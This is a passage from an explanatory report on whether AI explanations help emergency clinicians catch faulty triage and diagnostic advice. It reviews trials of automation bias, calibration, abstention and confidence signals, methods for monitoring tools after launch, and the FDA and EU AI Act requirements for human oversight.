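Yesil attributes the decline over the four weeks to fatigue during shifts. That doesn't quite follow, because physicians start each shift more rested than they finished the last one. It seems more likely that the novelty wore off or that physicians decided the tool wasn't worth the effort. Even within a shift, fatigue is only one possible explanation. Later hours may be busier, or physicians may spend them finishing cases for which they had already consulted the tool.

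Physicians' odds of opening SHAKED were about three times as high for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98, 95% confidence interval 1.58 to 5.63). This suggests that they weighed the effort against the likely benefit, so lower use does not necessarily mean a decline in care.

The summary of the trial does not say what explanations the physicians saw, and the comparison between units tested the whole tool. But the figures apply to any safeguard that someone has to open and read. Such a safeguard catches at most:

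share of errors caught = share of cases in which staff open it × share of errors they recognise when they do

Suppose physicians recognise 80% of an AI's errors when they read its explanations. They would catch 54% of all errors if they read the explanations in 68% of cases, but 24% if they read them in 30% of cases, with the same explanations and the same skill. The real figure could be higher if physicians open explanations mainly when something seems wrong, or lower if errors are most common in cases that look routine.

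Whether explanations help depends a lot on where the software puts the AI's advice. If one click opens both the advice and the explanation, a tired physician who doesn't click gets no benefit from either but can't be misled by the advice. It is more dangerous to show the advice automatically and require a click for the reasons. At three in the morning, a suggested level IV beside the breathless woman's name will influence the nurse just as it did at the start of the night, while the list containing "six visits this year" stays closed.

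A one-line reason next to the advice would avoid this and fit the request for short explanations better than a separate page. But showing the reason won't make anyone think about it, since the sepsis alerts that staff left unacknowledged were also on their screens.

### Which mistakes people catch when they do read

A trial in a paediatric emergency department shows which errors clinicians can miss even when they open and edit AI-drafted documents. The trial did not test explanations, but it counted both the errors clinicians removed and those they left, which live studies rarely do.

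*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in which researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents assembled from a standard template or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of those drafts before signing them.

| Error in the AI's drafts | Number | Clinicians corrected |
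|---|---:|---:|
| Statement with no support in the record | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) |

The difference is too large to be due to chance alone, although one clinician may have made several of the errors in a row.

The second kind is harder to catch, as an invented example shows. Suppose a physician examines the breathless woman and writes "PE: normal", meaning physical examination, but the software expands this to "pulmonary embolism: none found". The error is easy to miss because the sentence is about the right patient, her physician had the condition in mind, and the record does contain "PE: normal". The next physician to see her may not look for a clot because the summary lists it as ruled out. If the software had instead added an operation she never had, her physician would probably have noticed at once, because nothing in the record or in their memory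 of her would match it.

The errors left in the trial's final documents were less dangerous than this. The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records for physicians as seriously consequential, and families understood the instructions about equally well with either kind of document. But the trial covered only one department and 58 AI drafts, so it provides little evidence about rare, serious errors.

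The number of edits was a poor sign of safety. Clinicians changed 83% of the drafts and still left 16 wrong expansions, so a hospital that counted only edits would have thought the review was working. Editing can also remove good material. In a test outside live care reported in JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, six Korean emergency physicians edited AI discharge notes, and the edited notes scored slightly lower for completeness than the drafts.

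The same weakness probably affects the review of explanations. A physician can catch a mistyped heart rate by taking the patient's pulse, but a reason that the software took from the record and misinterpreted is much easier to accept. In drafts, software could show the original "PE" beside its expansion so that the physician can compare them. The trial did not test this, but it would take less reading than searching the record for each sentence's source.

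### A live comparison with and without reasons

None of these live studies compared the same emergency AI with and without its explanations. The Beijing researchers randomly assigned days to AI or no AI. Taylor and colleagues used a before-and-after comparison. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) used the same design to study an alert for nurses at two emergency departments in San Diego.

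There is also randomised evidence for sepsis alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of 11 studies, found three that measured what happened after an alert went live. One was a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% with usual care. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but because the control group had no alert, the trial did not test whether explaining an alert makes a difference.

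Hospitals may have avoided the comparison partly because it seems to require so many patients. If explanations reduced the share of critically ill patients missed at triage from 0.9% to 0.8%, researchers would need around 130,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That reduction is about a third of the effect of the entire Beijing tool. Enrolling both groups would take more than two and a half years at the Beijing study's rate of roughly 280 patients a day.

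A trial that measured how staff respond to wrong recommendations would need far fewer patients. As calculated earlier, detecting a rise in rejections from 50% to 60% takes nearly 400 decisions about wrong advice in each group. If a triage tool were wrong for one patient in ten, 8,000 patients would provide enough of these decisions for both groups, and the Beijing department could see that many in about a month. The trial would need somewhat more patients because each nurse would make many of the decisions, and researchers would have to follow patients long enough to learn which recommendations had been wrong.

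Most of the equipment needed to test whether explanations help nurses catch errors already exists. The tool in Taylor's study asked nurses to agree or disagree with every recommendation and to record their own triage level. A hospital using such a tool could hide the written justification on randomly chosen days, then compare how often nurses rejected wrong levels, and how often they rejected right ones, with and without it.

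## What other safeguards catch bad predictions, and where do explanations fit?

An explanation helps only if a busy clinician reads it and recognises the fault. Other safeguards can find faults before a tool reaches the department, block some bad outputs automatically, or show clinicians which outputs most need a second look. Many of them work better when they include a reason, though often a simpler one than a SHAP list or a heat map.

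### Testing on local patients, group by group

Before using a triage tool, a hospital can test it on past records, or run it live without showing staff its predictions, and compare those predictions with what happened to the patients. This can reveal poor calibration, a badly chosen cut-off, or a shortcut that worked only where the developers trained the model. Such faults can be severe, as with the X-ray model that almost stopped detecting fluid in the lungs at a new hospital.

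A good overall result can still hide a group for whom the tool works badly. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 90% for true emergencies, and a tenth of the patients with emergencies need an interpreter:

| | True emergencies | Identified | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Need an interpreter | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 830 | 70 | 92.2% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

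The overall figure is an average weighted by the size of each group:

0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 92.2% ≈ 90%

The tool is almost four times as likely to miss patients who need an interpreter. But if it worked as well for them as for everyone else, overall sensitivity would rise only to about 92%, so a hospital that checked just the overall figure would hardly notice the problem.

Measuring a tool's sensitivity in a small group of patients takes a lot of data. If the tool identifies 70 of 100 emergencies in such a group, its true sensitivity there is probably between 60% and 78%, clearly worse than 90%. But a test with 100 emergencies in total would include only about ten from this group. If the tool identified seven of them, the plausible range would be 40% to 89%, which is too wide to show how dangerous the tool is for these patients. Hospitals may have to pool their records to get enough cases.

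They also need a sound definition of a correct output. Whether the patient needed intensive care within a day is a better standard than whether the tool's output matched the nurse's judgment.

Explanations can help once the counts have revealed a gap. If the lists for many of the 30 missed patients include "normal breathing rate", but the records show that nobody measured it, the developers know what to fix.

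### Checking the inputs

Software can check a patient's data before the model runs. A range check rejects a heart rate of 800 but has to accept a mistyped 180. Comparing the value with an earlier reading is more likely to catch the mistake. If the ambulance crew recorded 85 for the breathless woman 20 minutes earlier, the software can prompt the nurse to take her pulse again. The same comparison can catch a falsely normal value, such as 80 typed for 130.

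In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance for developers, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends telling clinicians about missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. But emergency records have so many blank fields that clinicians would soon ignore a warning for each one. The software could instead try several plausible values and warn the nurse only if the prediction changes: "Breathing rate missing. Risk is 12% if normal, 31% if fast." This is a small counterfactual explanation, and the nurse can act on it by measuring the patient's breathing rate.

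Another check compares the patient with those in the training data. If developers trained the model only on adults, the software can warn that a 15-year-old is younger than any patient in that data. It can also look for unusual combinations of values that are each ordinary on their own. A useful warning would identify what is unusual, so the physician can judge whether it matters for this patient.

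Neither check can use facts that nobody recorded, such as the woman's swollen calf. A patient can also resemble thousands of others in the training data and still get a wrong prediction.

### Models that decline to answer

Some models can abstain when their output is too uncertain, leaving the decision to staff. Suppose a tool would be wrong for 10 of 100 patients, but it abstains for 20 patients, including 6 of those 10. It then gives 80 answers with 4 errors, so its error rate falls from 10% to 5%.

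Whether patients benefit depends on how accurately nurses assess the other 20. The tool would have been right for 14 of them, or 70%. If staff follow the tool for everyone else and nurses are right for 16 of the 20, total errors fall from 10 to 8. If nurses are right for only 13, total errors rise to 11. Abstaining therefore helps only when staff do better than the tool on the patients it is likely to get wrong, who may be difficult for staff to assess too.

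*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* includes a rough test of this idea, using visual puzzles and people who were not acting as clinicians. The AI was right on 60% of the puzzles. Twenty participants saw the probability it gave each possible answer, and 60.5% of their own answers were correct. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if they had used the AI's answer whenever its top choice was well ahead of the second, and the participant's answer otherwise.

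That gain came mainly from stopping people from overruling the AI's correct answers. Under the calculated policy, the share of correct answers that stood rose from 75.8% to 95.0%, while the share of wrong answers that ended up corrected fell slightly, from 37.5% to 31.2%. Before letting any output stand automatically, an emergency department would want to know whether the policy was catching more errors or preserving more correct answers.

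A tool that abstains should also give the reason. If it reports "no breathing rate recorded", the nurse knows to go back and measure it, whereas "uncertain" only adds to the nurse's workload. The hospital should check which patients the tool abstains on. If most abstentions involve patients who need an interpreter, those patients lose whatever benefit the tool offers.

### Showing how confident the AI is

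A confidence figure beside each output is useful only if outputs with higher confidence are more likely to be correct. Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, using 16,107 adult walk-in visits to a German emergency department. The 16 models assigned levels on the Emergency Severity Index, and the researchers compared these with the nurses' levels.

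Agreement ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A two-level disagreement lowers the score four times as much as a one-level disagreement. Only an approach that led a model through triage in structured steps came close to the usual agreement between human raters. The instructions given to a model seemed to matter more than its size or design, so a hospital needs to test the complete setup it plans to use.

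The researchers measured the models' stated confidence with the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, they sort the outputs into groups with similar confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nᵦ/N) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here nᵦ is the number of outputs in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to its predictions for 60 patients, of which 75% are correct, and 70% confidence to its predictions for another 40, of which 60% are correct. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

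Across the 16 models, the ECE ranged from 0.099 to 0.355, and most models were overconfident. At the upper end, predictions made with 90% confidence might be right about 55% of the time. Predictions counted as right if they matched the nurse, so nurses' mistakes could account for some of the apparent overconfidence, but they seem unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points.

A hospital can use local data to correct a model's average overconfidence. If answers marked "90%" are right 70% of the time, the software can display 70% instead. But if the model gives 90% for nearly every patient, those scores will all change to 70%, and the physician still can't tell which answers to doubt.

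Benning and colleagues also found substantial variation between repeated runs in 23% of the cases they checked. That is alarming in a triage tool, but the software could easily run the model several times and flag any patient whose triage level changes. This check would miss errors that the model makes consistently.

Even good confidence figures don't always help more than explanations. In the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's wrong answers, while those who saw a language model's written explanation corrected 16.2%, though the difference between formats was not statistically significant. On logic questions from a law school admission test, people corrected 35.0% with probabilities, 47.5% with written explanations, and 27.5% when they saw only the AI's answer.

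The logic result is some of the better evidence that explanations can help people find errors. It makes sense because readers can check a logical argument using only what is on the page. But a rationale for sending the breathless woman home can be logical throughout and still be wrong because nobody examined her calf.

### A coloured warning for doubtful advice

The trial of ChatGPT-4o in Pakistan showed that planted errors could mislead physicians trained in AI. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in a second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In that trial, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

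Half the design was a plain statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, shown to the treatment group but not to the control group. The other half was a rating and a coloured signal for each recommendation. According to the trial's registry record on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average would set the colour:

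- red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
- orange if it was above that but below 100%
- green only if it was 100%.

If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, for example, ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% would average 80% and produce a red signal.

Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those cases would be about 15 points. By the same calculation, planted errors in the earlier trial lowered scores on the affected cases by roughly 28 points. The signals may therefore have prevented around half the loss, although the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT.

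This is encouraging because the comparison was randomised and half the advice was wrong. But the score covers the diagnosis, supporting evidence and next steps across all six cases, so it doesn't show how many planted errors physicians rejected or whether the colours made them doubt any good advice. The physicians also saw both parts of the remedy together, so either could have produced most of the benefit.

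Planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to spot. The researchers put them into the text, so the three rating models were unlikely to make the same ones. Real mistakes could be shared. If language models tend to miss the same rare disease, all three may approve a recommendation that misses it, and the physician will see a reassuring colour. The overconfidence in the German benchmark suggests the same danger, because the average of three inflated ratings is also inflated. Repeating the trial with ChatGPT's own errors would be a much harder test.

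The planned session allowed about 75 minutes for six cases, far more time than an emergency physician usually has. Prompts that work in a small test can also fail at scale. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes non-AI prompts in electronic records that were meant to improve diabetes care for older adults. Guideline adherence rose by about 5 points in a pilot at two clinics, but the randomised trial that followed found no effect.

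This trial suggests that physicians can benefit from a coloured signal that gives no reason. Adding a reason could still make the signal more useful. For example, "Red: the advice does not account for the raised carbon dioxide" would show the physician where to look. The reason would take time to read, but it would appear only for doubtful recommendations.

### Recording a judgement first

Clinicians might be less likely to follow a wrong AI suggestion if they record their own assessment before seeing it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which may have encouraged the readers to trust the rest.

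Recording a judgement first doesn't guarantee independent thinking afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. Some changed a rating because the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, while others trusted the AI more than themselves. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. In the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, the order of presentation made no significant difference to final accuracy.

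The method has a practical advantage even so, because it shows when the clinician and the AI disagree. Suppose a nurse and a tool each answer a yes-or-no triage question correctly for 80 of 100 patients, and their mistakes are independent:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nurse right | 64 | 16 |
| Nurse wrong | 16 | 4 |

The nurse and the AI disagree about 32 patients, who include 16 of the AI's 20 errors. If the software shows an explanation only for those 32, the nurse reads a third as many explanations and can still catch most of the errors. The other four are missed because the nurse makes the same mistake as the AI. In practice, more than four would probably be missed, since a misleading case can lead both to the same wrong answer.

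Triage nurses have to choose a level anyway, so hiding the AI's level until they have chosen adds little work. Reconsidering their choice after seeing the AI's takes longer. In a department with 280 patients a day, an extra 20 seconds per patient would add about 93 minutes of nursing time. If nurses reconsidered only when the two levels differed, that would fall to about 30 minutes. For a patient in cardiac arrest, even a few seconds spent on a form would be too long.

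### Monitoring after launch

A tool that passes local testing can get worse when the hospital's laboratory equipment, records system or mix of patients changes. Monitoring means continuing to compare the tool's outputs with patient outcomes and recording when staff override it. Unlike an explanation, monitoring doesn't depend on physicians opening a display late in a shift.

The override rate, the share of a tool's outputs that nurses reject, is hard to interpret by itself. A rate of 2% may mean that the tool is excellent or that nurses have stopped checking it, while 40% may mean that the tool is poor or that nurses distrust a good one. The hospital has to find out whether the tool's output or the nurse's decision was right, such as by reviewing patients who needed intensive care after a low triage level or who returned within three days. This review will miss patients who go to another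 hospital.

Detecting a decline also takes time. Suppose a department sees 20 true emergencies a month and the tool's sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%. The expected number of misses rises from two a month to four, but a tool that still had 90% sensitivity would miss four or more by chance in about one month out of eight. After six months, 24 misses instead of the expected 12 would be strong evidence of a fault. For a group with only two emergencies a month, even a year of data might not be enough to show whether sensitivity had dropped.

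Explanations from thousands of patients could warn the hospital of a problem before outcomes are known. If the average contribution of breathing rate suddenly falls to almost zero, a software update may have stopped sending it to the model. A count of missing values would also catch that fault. Attributions would add more if the values still arrived but were in the wrong units or attached to the wrong field.

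### What US rules ask for

In the United States, decision-support software for clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information, and it must support a clinician's decision without directing it. It must also let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

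The last condition creates little legal incentive to provide explanations in emergency care. In guidance dated 29 January 2026, which is not legally binding, FDA says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the condition because the clinician probably won't have time to review the basis for its output. FDA lists sepsis and stroke alerts as devices, along with software that uses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to detect deterioration. Software that analyses scans is a device whatever explanation it provides.

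It is less clear whether FDA would regulate a language model that suggests diagnoses for the breathless woman as a device. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for some tools that suggest a diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, if a clinician reviews the result. But this policy excludes a tool that recommends care for acute back pain when the patient may need immediate treatment. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, software for settings FDA might consider time-critical still has a higher risk of counting as a device.

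The guidance also describes explanations that cover much more than influential factors. It recommends that developers state the required inputs, describe the patients in the training and validation data, report groups for whom performance is untested or variable, and flag any inputs missing for the individual patient. Much of this information comes from the other safeguards, and including it in the explanation lets clinicians use it.

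### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, as RAYVN's *Emergency Dispatch AI Is High-Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires a design that allows human oversight, and the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output.

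Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under existing EU safety law, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

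The rules will cover Annex III systems already on the market by the first date only if someone substantially modifies them later, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A triage tool that a private hospital buys next year could therefore stay outside these rules for a long time.

The duties for medical devices may also shrink. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission can limit several of them, including transparency and oversight, where device law already gives equal protection. But the amendments help with subgroup testing. Orrick explains that they give more developers a legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards, though they don't require anyone to look for bias.

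Article 86 gives patients a separate right to an explanation when a hospital uses an Annex III system to make a decision that significantly affects their health. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the text on the AI Act Service Desk. The right covers triage tools, but not a scan reader that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. It could help the breathless woman find out why she waited four hours, but it would not help the nurse notice the error during the wait.

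The law also does not define a meaningful explanation, as Ankolekar (2026) points out in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*. A clinician who has already deferred to the AI may just pass on its conclusion to the patient. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommended, how confident it was, where it is known to perform badly and what the alternatives were.

### Being able to review advice and actually reviewing it

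Both sets of rules rely on a clinician who can examine an output and reject it. The experiments support relying on clinicians when the error is obvious and the clinician knows the task well. Intensive care physicians stopped most of the extreme doses in the simulated ward, and the critical care physicians in the sepsis experiment improved on much of the poor advice they received.

The assumption is weaker for less obvious errors. Heat maps did little to protect hospital clinicians from a biased AI. The physicians in the first Pakistani trial had plenty of time and met most of Article 14's requirements for a human overseer, but flawed recommendations still misled them. This evidence is consistent with FDA's view that urgent decisions leave too little time for review, but it does not follow that clinicians with enough time will rely on their own judgement.

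Regulators could test the assumption directly. The FDA already says some developers may need usability tests to show that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation. If a developer claims that an explanation makes a tool safer, such a test could compare clinicians' decisions with and without the explanation, as in the trial design suggested earlier. It should use errors the tool actually made and give clinicians only as much time as they would have at work.
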